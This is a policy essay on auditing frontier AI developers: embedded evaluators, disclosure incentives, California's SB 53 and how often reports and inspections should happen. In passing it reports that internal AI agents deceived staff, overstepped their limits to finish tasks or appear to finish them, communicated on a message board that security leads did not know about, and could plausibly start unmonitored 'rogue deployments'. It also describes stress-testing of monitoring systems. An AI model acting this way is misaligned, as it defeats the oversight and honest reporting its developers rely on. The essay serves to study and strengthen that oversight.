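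Computing use also suits an automated feed because it is easy to express in numbers. Suppose a developer has 10,000 specialised chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, but its list of training runs and other jobs accounts for only 7 million. The missing 200,000 chip-hours would keep about 278 chips busy all month. The gap could come from an undeclared training run, an agent using computing power without permission, or poor bookkeeping, and the overseer would have to ask which.

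The last explanation is quite plausible, since METR found that developers differ in how thoroughly they track internal computing use. Even accurate records would show only how much computing a job used. A developer could use the same number of chip-hours to make a model safer or to make it better at hacking.

Evaluators inside the company can find out what a job was for. They can test live systems, read internal records and question the staff who built the safeguards, then compare what they find. If a policy requires a person to review every serious flag within a day, evaluators can check the dates in the records and ask the reviewer how flags are handled at weekends.

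### The first evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

The first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems took place at Anthropic in March 2026. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the company's systems for monitoring and securing its agents. METR (2026) reports that Anthropic gave Rein substantial access and made staff available throughout.

Rein found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since patched. Anthropic fixed one gap in monitoring within 24 hours of METR identifying it. METR judged that none of the vulnerabilities severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. It also said that one vulnerability would have been very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which is good evidence that inside access can reveal problems that outside testing would miss.

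The pilot was small, however, with one person examining a subset of the systems. METR's account does not mention any test of whether flags reached the right people in time, or describe a formal procedure for escalating a problem if Anthropic had refused to fix it.

OpenAI hosted the second embedded assessment in July and August, after the break-in at Hugging Face. *METR's Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration (2026)* names the three investigators as Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but stayed for six to address limitations in early versions of their report.

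The three investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries to review. They could not read all of that themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000 in API credits, which pay for using AI models through a software interface. Charnock and colleagues write that the investigators could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

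OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the published report, except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. Readers have to trust METR on this, but they at least have its account of whether the redactions matter.

METR had better terms for its study of internal agents at four companies earlier in the year. It got access to each company's most capable internal models, including the raw text of their reasoning, and could publish its report without the companies' approval.

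A third exercise was more like the one at Anthropic. An employee from METR and another from Redwood Research spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's internal monitoring for misaligned behaviour. METR announced on 22 October that they had found several new vulnerabilities.

Both tests of internal monitoring found new problems within three weeks, with only one or two people working on each test. This suggests that such problems are fairly common and that short visits are worthwhile. The tests provide much less evidence about how many problems remain, because such small teams probably did not find them all in three weeks.

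### Visits or a permanent desk?

Charnock and colleagues compare three lengths of assessment. A fixed assessment ends on an agreed date, so both sides can plan for it, but the evaluators may run out of time to investigate an unexpected finding. A flexible assessment ends when the evaluators have met agreed criteria, such as completing a set of tests. This gives them time to follow up on unexpected findings, but costs are unpredictable and the two sides may disagree about when the work is done. A continuous assessment has no end date, and the evaluators stay on as the company's systems change.

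The main argument for continuous assessment is that periodic visits leave gaps. If evaluators came for three weeks every quarter, a weakness that appeared the day after they left could last the ten weeks until they returned. Permanent evaluators could also check that a repair still works after later changes, and would not have to relearn the company's systems each quarter.

Charnock and colleagues conclude that continuous assessment is probably already justified at frontier developers. Where there are too few evaluators, they would accept periodic, flexible visits, with extra reviews after serious incidents or material changes. They admit a permanent team is hard to justify where systems change slowly, but they expect such cases to be uncommon.

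Under the proposal, evaluators with continuous access would tell the company about problems as they find them, but would need to publish a detailed report only once a quarter. The report would cover their evidence, their uncertainties and any recommendations the company has not yet followed. The company could redact sensitive information, but not findings that are merely embarrassing. It would also publish a response, with a plan and reasons for rejecting any advice.

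This division makes sense because Anthropic's engineers needed to know about the monitoring gap that day, while an immediate public notice would have helped attackers. A quarterly report gives the company time to repair such gaps and still lets the public see whether it did.

Under the proposal, evaluators would start with the same access as employees who do similar work. The company would grant requests for more access unless it had a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to give them. A senior employee responsible for safety would oversee the response to findings, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body. In time, the evaluators could take the worst unresolved cases to a government agency.

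In a voluntary arrangement, evaluators have only the rights in their contract. If a company refuses them access, they can say so publicly, and the embarrassment may persuade the company to grant it. But they can't order the company to hand over a transcript, as a regulator with legal powers could.

The two leading companies have promised at least part of what continuous monitoring involves. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both how it trains models and the finished products. The evaluators would get desks, company laptops and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026)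 reported the commitment on 12 September.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then also promised employee-like access for independent evaluators. Charnock and colleagues describe only Amodei's commitment as ongoing. This difference matters because a company could give evaluators excellent access for three weeks and then end it.

Anthropic has started to keep its promise. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. The company is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and has held early discussions with Hugging Face. By early December the METR team had been in place for about seven weeks, so the case for permanent evaluators still rests mostly on the short pilots and on how fast the systems change.

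### How much can an auditor rule out?

An auditor who spends a long time at a developer can still reach an unreliable conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can support, regardless of its length. The table also lists what an auditor at each level could still miss.

| Level | How the auditor works | What could still go unnoticed | Status |
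|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on the company's information and mainly examines a particular system | Problems elsewhere in the company, or false information | The peak of current practice, recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's word and considers risks across the company | Careful, deliberate concealment | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
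| AAL-3 | Takes still less on trust | Some serious deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out materially significant deception | Small deceptions that would not change the conclusion | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a company secretly runs a more capable model than the one it gives auditors to test. At AAL-1, an auditor could test the official model properly and never suspect that the other exists. At AAL-2, an auditor might see an unexplained training run in the computing records. To rule out a secret model, an auditor would need to confirm that the records were complete, and only AAL-4 provides that kind of assurance.

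Embedded evaluators seem closest to AAL-2. They see much more than an outside tester, but because their access is similar to an employee's, they have some of the same blind spots. In July, the leaders of OpenAI's security team did not know about the message board that OpenAI's agents were using. An evaluator with the same access might not have known either, unless they happened to talk to the one team that had seen the warning signs.

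Higher levels of assurance will probably cost more, since auditors have to check what they previously took on trust. Brundage and colleagues want companies, governments and philanthropists to fund research that would make the top two levels technically possible and affordable.

The OpenAI investigation gives a rough idea of what deep access costs today. The API credits came to about $67,000 for each day on site, so a team working 250 days a year at that rate would spend about $17 million on AI analysis alone. This is probably a high estimate, because an ordinary day should cost far less than a day spent reconstructing a hack by a large group of agents. Even $17 million would be a small expense for a company that spends billions on computing, but it would be a large one for a nonprofit.

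### Secrets, privacy and a shortage of evaluators

An evaluator who works in a developer's office will overhear confidential information. Developers may reasonably fear that details of their training methods will reach a competitor, or that a hacker will steal them from the evaluator. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers later probed METR's public infrastructure. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information.

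Having evaluators work on site can reduce this danger. They use the company's laptops, the company logs what they open, and they take no copies home. With remote testing, the developer often has to send access credentials over the internet, and a thief who gets into the evaluators' network may find them.

A company has less control over what evaluators remember. Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before evaluators can join a competitor. They point out that the company's own employees may be able to move to a rival immediately, so an evaluator bound by a waiting period could pose less risk than an employee.

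Legal exposure is harder to avoid. A US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on its data breach, and a court could order the disclosure of evaluators' notes too. While embedded assessments remain voluntary, only companies that agree to them take on this risk, which is a good argument for making them mandatory for every frontier developer.

Monitoring internal agents raises fewer privacy problems than monitoring public products, because most of the agents' transcripts concern the company's own work. But staff messages contain personal information, and monitoring a public chatbot would involve conversations that users expected to be private. An evaluator can often use software to scan many conversations and report totals, so that people read only a small sample.

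Brundage and colleagues also suggest having AI summarise or analyse material too sensitive to share directly. Evaluators would then depend on the AI's accuracy, so they would need to test it on material they are allowed to read. The original conversations could stay on the company's computers, just as health records stay in secure research facilities that check what researchers take out.

The shortage of evaluators may be the most serious practical obstacle. METR took part in all three exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI, and Redwood Research took part in two of them. An evaluator who works permanently at one company has less time for other companies' models. If the same few people assess every developer, they may also miss the same kinds of problems at each one.

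Funding for this work is growing quickly. METR said in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each of the two companies expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. A large consulting firm can hire and train far more people than a nonprofit can, but learning to tell whether a model is deceiving its testers takes time.

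The Accenture partnership also raises a question about independence. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators should avoid significant commercial ties to the companies they assess, and a joint plan to invest billions looks like such a tie. Anthropic acknowledges that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation. A levy on all frontier developers, paid into a common fund that chooses the evaluators, would weaken the link between a company and its assessor.

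Staff may also behave differently when evaluators are around. They might keep quiet in meetings or move awkward conversations to channels the evaluators can't see. But some employees may tell an evaluator about a concern they never raised with their manager. The pilots were too short and too technical to show which effect is stronger.

Evaluators can protect themselves to some extent by testing what they are told. If engineers say that monitoring covers every agent, an evaluator can start an agent and see whether its transcript appears. Tests like this are less useful for questions of judgement, such as whether managers ignored a warning because a release was due. To answer those, evaluators need employees to talk to them, which is more likely if the agreement protects employees from retaliation.

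## Does frequent reporting make a developer know its own systems better?

Frequent reporting can teach a developer more about its own systems if it requires measurements the developer would otherwise skip. But a developer that must disclose whatever it finds may prefer not to test. Which effect is stronger depends more on whether the tests are required than on how often reports are due.

### How a deadline can pay for measurement

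Suppose a regulator wants to know what share of a company's internal AI agents ran without monitoring, and nobody at the company has ever counted. Staff could compile the figure by hand from several teams' records, which would take three weeks of work for each report. Or engineers could spend 20 weeks building software that counts automatically, after which each report would take half a week.

By the eighth report, both methods have taken 24 weeks of work, and after that the software saves time. Reaching that point takes eight years with yearly reports, so a sensible manager would keep counting by hand. It takes two years with quarterly reports and eight months with monthly ones. Once the software exists, staff can check the figure on any day and may spot a problem between reports.

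This is the best argument for frequent reports, but it applies only to things that software can count. For harder questions, a developer may rely on opinion, as Anthropic did for its February report when it surveyed staff about how much AI was speeding up research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) cites earlier METR research showing how hard it is to get calibrated answers (ones whose confidence matches how often they are right) from similar surveys. Anthropic might learn little more about the speed-up by repeating such a survey every month.

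The private version of Anthropic's August report included figures for a leading indicator of the speed-up, which is better evidence than a survey. The reporting schedule may partly explain this improvement. But METR had also criticised the February edition in detail and expected Anthropic to revise the public text. Two editions from one company are too few to tell whether the deadline or the criticism mattered more.

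### Why a company might prefer not to know

The opposing argument comes from the economics of product quality. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considered sellers who know how good their products are and can prove it. Sellers of the best products disclose their quality. Buyers then assume that the silent sellers are worse than average, so the best of those disclose theirs too, and so on until buyers take silence as a sign of the worst quality. In this situation, no disclosure law is necessary.

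In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) studied sellers who learn a product's quality only by testing it. They found, in a result they called paradoxical, that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory.

Suppose, for example, that an AI company can run a free safety test that is equally likely to go well or badly. A good result would raise its profits by $2 million, and a bad one would cut them by $5 million, compared with what it would earn if customers knew it was untested.

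- **If disclosure is voluntary,** customers suspect that a silent company has tested its model and hidden a bad result. Silence therefore costs $5 million, and the company can't prove that it never ran the test. Testing costs it only $1.5 million on average, so it tests.
- **If disclosure is mandatory,** customers know that a company with a result would have had to publish it. They conclude that a silent company hasn't tested. Silence now costs nothing and testing still costs $1.5 million on average, so the company doesn't test.

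The argument assumes that tests are free, companies can prove their results, the government can tell who has tested, and customers are suspicious of companies that don't disclose results. The last assumption is doubtful. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin ran laboratory experiments in which people with private information disclosed good news and withheld bad news. The title of Public Citizen's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is* states the implication for shoppers. If customers don't punish silence enough, companies will test less under a voluntary system than Matthews and Postlewaite predicted.

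*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models a market in which testing a product costs money. Each firm knows what its own test would cost, but buyers don't. Some silent firms therefore don't know their product's risks, and buyers can't tell them apart from firms that are hiding something. Buyers treat silence as a bad sign, but a weaker one than an admission that the product is dangerous.

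In one of their examples, scaled up here, each firm has 1,000 possible customers. Before allowing for harm, 900 of them value the product at $5 and 100 value it at $7. The product will do each buyer an average of either $4 of harm (a 25% chance) or $6 (a 75% chance). Buyers bear the harm themselves, and the product costs nothing to make. A test that reveals which harm figure is right costs $200 for half the firms and $1,000 for the rest.

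Under mandatory disclosure, buyers expect $5.50 of harm from an untested product. Only the keenest 100 will buy it, at $1.50 each, so the firm earns $150. If a test shows $4 of harm, the firm can sell to all 1,000 people at $1 each. If the test shows $6, the firm can sell to only 100, also at $1 each.

Under voluntary disclosure, a firm that finds $6 of harm does not disclose it. Buyers anticipate this and expect about $5.71 of harm from any firm that discloses nothing, so such a firm can charge the 100 most eager buyers only $1.29.

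| | Mandatory disclosure | Voluntary disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Profit without a test | $150 | $129 |
| Profit if the test shows $4 of harm | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Profit if the test shows $6 of harm | $100 | $129, by staying silent |
| Average profit with a test, before paying for it | $325 | $346 |
| Gain from testing | $175 | $218 |
| Worth paying $200 for the test? | No | Yes |

In this example, mandatory disclosure reduces the gain from testing by about $21 because a firm can no longer hide a bad result, and by about another $21 because buyers no longer hold silence against a firm that hasn't tested. No firm tests under the mandatory rule, so nobody learns which products are safer. Society is slightly better off under the voluntary rule, by about $13 per firm after paying for the tests.

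In another of Polinsky and Shavell's examples, the chance of the lower harm is 80% instead of 25%. Firms with cheap tests then run them whether disclosure is voluntary or mandatory, and mandatory disclosure is better because buyers also learn about bad results. A disclosure duty is therefore most harmful when a firm was already close to not testing.

This suggests that the AI tests at risk are those with little commercial value. Developers will measure how well a model writes code whatever the law requires, because customers pay for that ability. They have much less commercial reason to test whether their own agents can evade monitoring. If they must also disclose a bad result, some may decide that the test isn't worth running.

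In the model, buyers suffer the harm, so they pay more for a product they know is safer. With frontier AI, most victims of a catastrophe would not be the developer's customers, and a customer who wants a coding assistant may not pay more to protect other people. If so, good safety results earn the developer little under either rule.

Bad test results may also hurt an AI developer more than they hurt the firm in the model. That firm can always use what it learns to set a better price, so a free test is always worth running. A developer might learn something that leads a regulator to restrict its best AI model, so it could have reason to refuse even a free test. Incident-report deadlines that start at discovery create a similar temptation not to look for incidents.

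Liability can restore the incentive to test. If a firm must pay for all the harm it causes, even if it wasn't careless, buyers no longer care about the risk, and Polinsky and Shavell find that the disclosure rule makes no difference. The firm still has a reason to test, because it wants to know how much it will have to pay. Liability works less well for catastrophes, since a company can't pay more than it has.

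### When the test itself is compulsory

A company that is legally required to run a test can't avoid a bad result by staying ignorant. Polinsky and Shavell note that mandatory disclosure would clearly be desirable if the government could perfectly control what firms find out. Required testing would also make voluntary disclosure work better, because customers would know that a silent company had a result to hide.

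The government doesn't have that much control, partly because it doesn't know what each test costs. In the example above, a test is worth $225 to society, so the government should require the $200 tests but not the $1,000 ones. If it couldn't tell which were which and made every firm test, society would be worse off than if nobody tested.

Cost is a weaker objection for frontier AI because the possible harm is so large. A $5 million test that removed a 1% chance of a $1 billion disaster would prevent $10 million in expected losses. A shortage of people who can run good tests probably limits testing more than money does.

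It's harder to decide what the tests should cover. Polinsky and Shavell give two examples from American product rules. Bicycle makers must test their brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one, and they don't have to test how long brake cables last. Mattress makers must test whether a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke from a burning one is poisonous.

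A statute that listed AI tests in the same way would probably leave similar gaps. Before the summer of 2026, legislators could easily have thought of testing whether one agent can escape onto the internet, but few would have thought of testing whether thousands of agents would leave one another messages in a shared internal system.

Independent evaluators, which the EU's Code of Practice normally requires, can fill some of these gaps because they can choose new tests as they learn about a system. Evaluators inside a company can go further, and at Anthropic and OpenAI they found weaknesses that the companies had missed. But where access is voluntary, a company that would rather not know about such weaknesses can refuse it.

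### California's "any assessment"

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to send the state "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of its models, according to the text reproduced by Public.Law. This sentence doesn't require the developer to carry out an assessment.

Suppose one developer runs six assessments of its internal agents in a quarter and learns from one of them that the agents can switch off a monitor, while a second developer runs none. The first must tell the state about the weakness, but the second apparently has nothing to send. "Any assessment" most naturally means whatever assessments the company has made, though a lawyer could argue that a duty to report every three months implies that there will be something to report.

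Read alone, the sentence therefore gives developers a reason to assess less. They also have a reason to call their work something else, such as an experiment, because this section of the statute doesn't define "assessment". The incentive is weaker than in the economists' models because the summaries are confidential, so a bad result won't put off customers. But a developer also gets no public credit for a good result.

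The duty to publish and follow a safety framework solves part of this problem. The framework must describe how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. It must also describe how the developer reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to use a model extensively internally. A developer would break the law if its framework promised quarterly assessments and it ran none.

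The framework makes it hard for a developer to do no assessments at all, but the developer chooses how often and how thoroughly to assess. It could promise a single assessment before extensive internal use begins. It might then not have to assess the model again for a year, even if it gave the model new tools every week.

A company that designs its own tests may design them to reveal little. *Test Design*, an economics paper about certification, finds that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose what information to provide. Suppose a framework sets a limit of 100 on a danger measure, and a model scores 40, 60, 80 and 95 in four successive quarters. A summary that records only four passes would hide the rise. The paper proposes a higher standard for passing, but SB 53 lets developers set their own.

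SB 53's ban on misleading statements also slightly discourages deliberate ignorance. A developer that called its internal agents safe without testing them would struggle to show that the claim was reasonable, though it could avoid this problem by not making the claim.

The legislature could fix most of this by requiring developers to assess internal use at least every three months and to list any important risks they didn't test for. A developer whose systems had barely changed could confirm that its last assessment still held and explain why. The careful developer in the example would have almost nothing extra to do, because it already does this work.

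### What quarterly accounts did to companies

Nobody has yet measured how the frequency of safety reports affects AI developers, but economists have studied the effects of more frequent financial reporting. Between 1950 and 1970, American public companies moved from yearly to half-yearly and then to quarterly reports. *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam, 2017) compared changes in investment at firms that began reporting more often with changes over the same period at firms that didn't.

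Firms that switched cut their annual investment from about 9% of total assets by about 1.5 to 1.9 percentage points, or roughly a sixth to a fifth. The researchers think managers became short-sighted. A new factory makes this quarter's accounts look worse, and its benefits may not appear for years.

The UK, however, required quarterly reports from 2007 to 2014, and *Impact of Reporting Frequency on UK Public Companies* (Pozen, Nallareddy and Rajgopal, 2017) found no material effect on investment. More financial analysts followed the companies, and the analysts' earnings forecasts became more accurate.

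The content of the reports may explain some of the difference. *Consequences of More Frequent Reporting* (Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal, 2021), the later version of their study, describes the British reports as less burdensome. A manager who can describe the quarter partly in words has less reason to cancel a project to protect a reported figure. The two studies are also about half a century apart, so other explanations are possible.

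Other research suggests that reporting more often helps most when a company chooses to do it. Butler and Kraft, in *Reporting Frequency Choice and the Capital Market Consequences*, examined 28,824 observations from 1950 to 1973. Share prices reflected information about annual earnings sooner at firms that reported quarterly than at firms that reported twice a year. Firms that chose to report more often improved on this measure, but the improvement was smaller at firms forced to by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. If AI developers are similar, Anthropic's voluntary risk reports are a poor guide to what a reluctant company would produce under a legal duty.

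The SEC now proposes to let companies report every six months instead of quarterly. *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the Investment Adviser Association, the CFP Board and the CFA Institute oppose the change because they think it would widen information gaps and raise costs for advisers and their clients. The campaign site Keep It Quarterly reports more than 200,000 public comments, 99% of them opposed, in *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026).

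The SEC's semi-annual reporting plan was still a proposal on 24 November, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) reported that a group of Wharton professors thought the SEC had overstated the plan's benefits and understated its harms. After more than fifty years of quarterly accounts, Americans still disagree about how often companies should report, so nobody should expect to get the interval for AI safety reports right at the first attempt.

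The danger of short-sightedness probably carries over to safety work. Suppose a team could spend five months building a test for a new kind of deception, or a week rerunning last quarter's tests. The new test would add nothing to the next quarterly report, while the old ones would fill several pages. A manager whose boss judges the team by its reports may choose the old tests. A regulator could reduce this pressure by asking developers to describe the tests they are building as well as those they have finished.

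The studies of company accounts measured investment, share prices and forecasts, not whether managers came to understand their own businesses better. A company's bookkeepers record its sales and costs anyway, so a quarterly report mostly publishes figures the company already has. An AI developer may have no record of how often its agents exceed their instructions, so it could learn more from the first request for that figure than a manufacturer would from its first quarterly report.

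Managers also have a strong reason to make each quarter's accounts look good because investors trade on them, and that reason doesn't apply to a confidential summary sent to California's Office of Emergency Services. The American study is a good reason to watch how safety teams spend their time, but we can't use it to estimate how much long-term work they would drop.

### What METR learned by asking four companies

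METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered four weeks in early 2026, is the closest thing in AI to a recurring report across several companies. METR obtained non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), this included how the companies use and monitor agents internally, incidents they hadn't made public, and cases where a model's written reasoning had been misleading. The companies also told METR that they hadn't intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible.

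The companies knew different amounts about themselves. For example, some tracked their internal computing use more closely than others. A company that can't answer a question about its own operations at least learns that nobody has been tracking the answer. It has more reason to start if it expects the same question next quarter, which is one reason to prefer recurring questions to a single survey.

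METR took many incidents from existing system cards, then added the private ones and cases of cheating in its own tests. It placed them all on one chart by how far the agent had knowingly overstepped its limits and how much it had tried to hide this. METR also ran six benchmarks and set agents eight open-ended challenges, including an attempt to hack METR's own infrastructure.

METR combined this evidence to reach conclusions that weren't in any company's answers. Agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. They couldn't have hidden a large one from a company that was actively investigating. Agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish hard tasks or appear to finish them, but METR knew of no egregious attempts, outside artificial scenarios, to gain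 long-term power.

METR says it could state a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed because the analysis was broad and its access was deep. It also considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for finding misaligned behaviour than assessing one model at launch. METR has a stake in this view because it ran the exercise, but an assessment of one model by one company could not have included the other companies' private incidents.

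The same heading in a quarterly report can therefore contain new knowledge or a new copy of old knowledge.

| Question | Answer that repackages | Answer that adds knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| What can internal agents do? | Scores from the last system card | Results from harder tasks set this quarter |
| How much does AI speed up research? | Another round of staff guesses | Timed comparisons of similar tasks done with and without AI |
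| Does monitoring work? | A description of the monitors | The share of staged attacks that reached a human reviewer |
| What went wrong? | Incidents that staff had already logged | The results of searching a random sample of unflagged transcripts |

The answers on the right take longer to produce, and staff rushing to finish a report before a release will be tempted to settle for the ones on the left.

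Reporting what some staff already know can still be useful if it reaches others who don't. At OpenAI, a monthly internal report that merely repeated what each team had seen might have helped staff connect the warning signs in May with the outage in July. The EU's Code of Practice similarly requires signatories to report the results of their risk-management assessments to the board or an equivalent body, as *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* explains.

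Outsiders can also give developers more reason to look for problems. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because it ran a broader set of evaluations and worked with a variety of external testers. A grade like this rewards a company for testing widely even when the results are bad. A regulator could do the same by asking how many new tests a developer ran before asking how many its models passed.

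A regulator could also require the developer to give the date each figure was last measured. If most of the figures in October's report were measured before July, the developer learned little from preparing it.

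## Does the reporting schedule change what a developer can hide?

The reporting schedule affects what a developer can hide when the thing being checked can be changed quickly. A company that knows when an inspector will arrive can tighten its safeguards that morning and loosen them the next day. It can't turn a dangerous model into a harmless one overnight, so the schedule matters much less for checking what a model can do.

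### Same number of inspections, different result

Economists study this problem with a simple inspection game. In each period, a firm can gain *b* by breaking a rule. If it does, it has a probability *p* of being caught and paying a penalty *F*. The firm complies when the expected penalty is at least as large as the gain, or *pF* ≥ *b*.

Suppose an AI developer saves $1 million a week by leaving most warnings from its monitoring software unread, and the penalty for getting caught is $20 million. The developer will read the warnings if the weekly chance of an inspection is at least 5%. The regulator can afford four inspections a year, and an inspector sees only what is happening that week.

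If the regulator announces the four weeks in advance, *p* is 1 in those weeks and 0 in the other 48. The developer reads its warnings for four weeks, saves $48 million over the rest of the year and never pays a penalty. If the regulator instead gives every week a 1 in 13 chance of inspection, it still carries out four inspections a year on average, but the expected penalty is about $1.54 million a week, so the developer complies all year.

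The regulator has to make a new random draw each week to decide whether to inspect. If it always stopped after four inspections a year, and the fourth came in August, the developer would know that it wouldn't be inspected again until January.

Random timing doesn't make up for a small penalty. With California's maximum civil penalty of $1 million, a 1 in 13 chance of inspection each week makes the expected fine only about $77,000. A fine that small would deter only shortcuts that save the developer very little, unless the developer also feared the publicity.

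The result also depends on the inspector seeing only the current week. If the software keeps a reliable record of which warnings staff opened, an inspector who arrives in March can see what happened in January. The developer would then save at most $12 million between quarterly inspections and pay $20 million at the next one, so even a fixed schedule would deter it. But if the penalty is a single lump sum, a developer that has already cut the corner for one week has no reason to stop, because it will pay the full amount anyway. A separate penalty for each week would give it a reason to stop.

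### When fixed dates are better

Regulators also inspect to gather information, and a fixed schedule can be better for that. In *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) modelled a firm whose quality is either high or low. Effort makes high quality more likely, but quality tends to persist for a while whatever the firm does. The firm earns more when it has a good reputation, and each inspection reveals its current quality to the public.

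If the regulator only wants to keep the firm working hard, the cheapest policy is to inspect at random, with the same chance at every moment. Under a fixed schedule, the firm's incentive to work is weakest just after an inspection, when the next one is furthest away. The interval has to be short enough to motivate the firm even then, which makes the incentive stronger than necessary for the rest of the interval.

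In the model, a fixed schedule can require more inspections than a random one. Let *k* be the cost of effort, *r* the rate at which the firm discounts the future, and *λ* the speed at which quality changes. The incentive the firm needs is *q* = *k*(*r* + *λ*)/*λ*. The longest fixed interval that provides this incentive is ln(1/*q*)/(*r* + *λ*), and the random inspection rate that provides it is (*r* + *λ*)*q*/(1 − *q*). If *r* is 0.1 and *λ* is 0.9 per year, and *k* is 0.45, then *q* is 0.5. A regulator must then inspect every 8.3 months on a fixed schedule, but only once a year on average at random, which is about 31% fewer inspections.

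If the regulator mainly wants information, inspections on fixed dates are best. Another visit the day after an inspection would reveal almost nothing new, so the regulator should wait until the firm's quality may have changed enough to make a visit worthwhile.

When both aims matter, the best policy can be a mixture. After each inspection, the firm gets a quiet period with no inspections. It then faces some chance of inspection on the day that period ends, and a constant chance from then on. In the example above, a three-month quiet period would require a 28% chance of inspection on its last day and about an 8% chance each month after that.

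Varas and colleagues found that fixed dates work better when inspections are cheap, and random dates work better when good behaviour is costly to the firm. For AI, this suggests that the schedule should depend on the kind of evidence. An automated count of unread warnings costs almost nothing to collect, so a regulator can collect it on a regular schedule. A three-week attempt to break a company's monitoring is expensive, and the company may be tempted to tidy up beforehand, so the case for keeping the date secret is stronger.

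The model assumes that the regulator can commit to its lottery. This is easier with many firms, because a regulator that promises to inspect a tenth of all restaurants each month can show that it did. With fewer than ten frontier developers, a developer inspected twice in a row may suspect a grudge. The regulator could address this by drawing the inspection dates with a method that others can verify afterwards.

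Random inspections are also less attractive when the law relies on firms to admit their own violations. In *Relational enforcement*, Wagner and Knoepfle (2021) studied a regulator that wants firms to comply and to disclose when they don't. The best arrangement they found inspects firms at predictable intervals and suspends inspections while a firm admits that it is out of compliance. A fixed schedule might therefore suit a regime built on safe harbours.

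### Why a regulator might wait before judging

More frequent information can weaken incentives. Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, studied partners who can't see how hard the others work and must judge effort from noisy results. When the partners are patient, getting results sooner makes cooperation harder to sustain.

Noisy results lead to undeserved punishments. Suppose a firm that behaves well still gets bad results in 20% of weeks, and a firm that cheats gets them in 60%. Cheating for a week is worth $1 million. The overseer could judge the firm every week, or wait two weeks and punish it only if the results were bad in both.

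| | Judged weekly | Judged every two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an honest firm is punished | 20% | 4% |
| Chance after one week of cheating | 60% | 12% |
| Smallest penalty that deters cheating | $2.5 million | $12.5 million |
| Average cost to an honest firm | $0.5 million a week | $0.25 million a week |

Both methods deter cheating, but waiting halves the cost to honest firms. Waiting four weeks would halve it again, but the overseer would then need a penalty of $312.5 million to deter cheating.

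This works only under fairly strict conditions. The evidence must be noisy, since with perfect information nobody gets punished by mistake. Large penalties must be possible. Punishment must also be wasteful, as it is when partners stop working together and both lose. A fine moves money from the firm to the state, so society loses less when an honest firm pays one.

Most importantly, this argument assumes that the firm doesn't see the results early. If it knows that the first week went well, it can cheat in the second without any risk. An AI developer sees its own logs before anyone else does, so this is a weak argument for letting developers report less often. It's a much better argument against punishing a company for every bad number. A regulator could collect data every day and judge it only once a quarter.

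### Cleaner air every sixth day

The clearest field evidence on predictable monitoring comes from air pollution in the United States. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits particles in the air, and counties that exceed the limits face costly restrictions. To save money, the EPA lets many monitoring sites sample the air only one day in six, and publishes the schedule in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite readings to examine pollution on the other five days.

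The study covered 1,193 sites from 2001 to 2013. Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days than on monitored ones, and the unmonitored days didn't differ significantly from one another. Sites that sampled every day had no gap, and neither did areas around monitors for pollutants with no legal limit. When sites on the six-day schedule closed, the gap disappeared, mainly because pollution rose on the formerly monitored days.

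A gap of 1.6% is modest, roughly the difference between weekdays and weekends. But it was over 7% when the previous month's pollution had exceeded the annual limit, and close to zero when the air had recently been clean. The average understates the problem because the gaming happened mainly when a county most needed a good reading.

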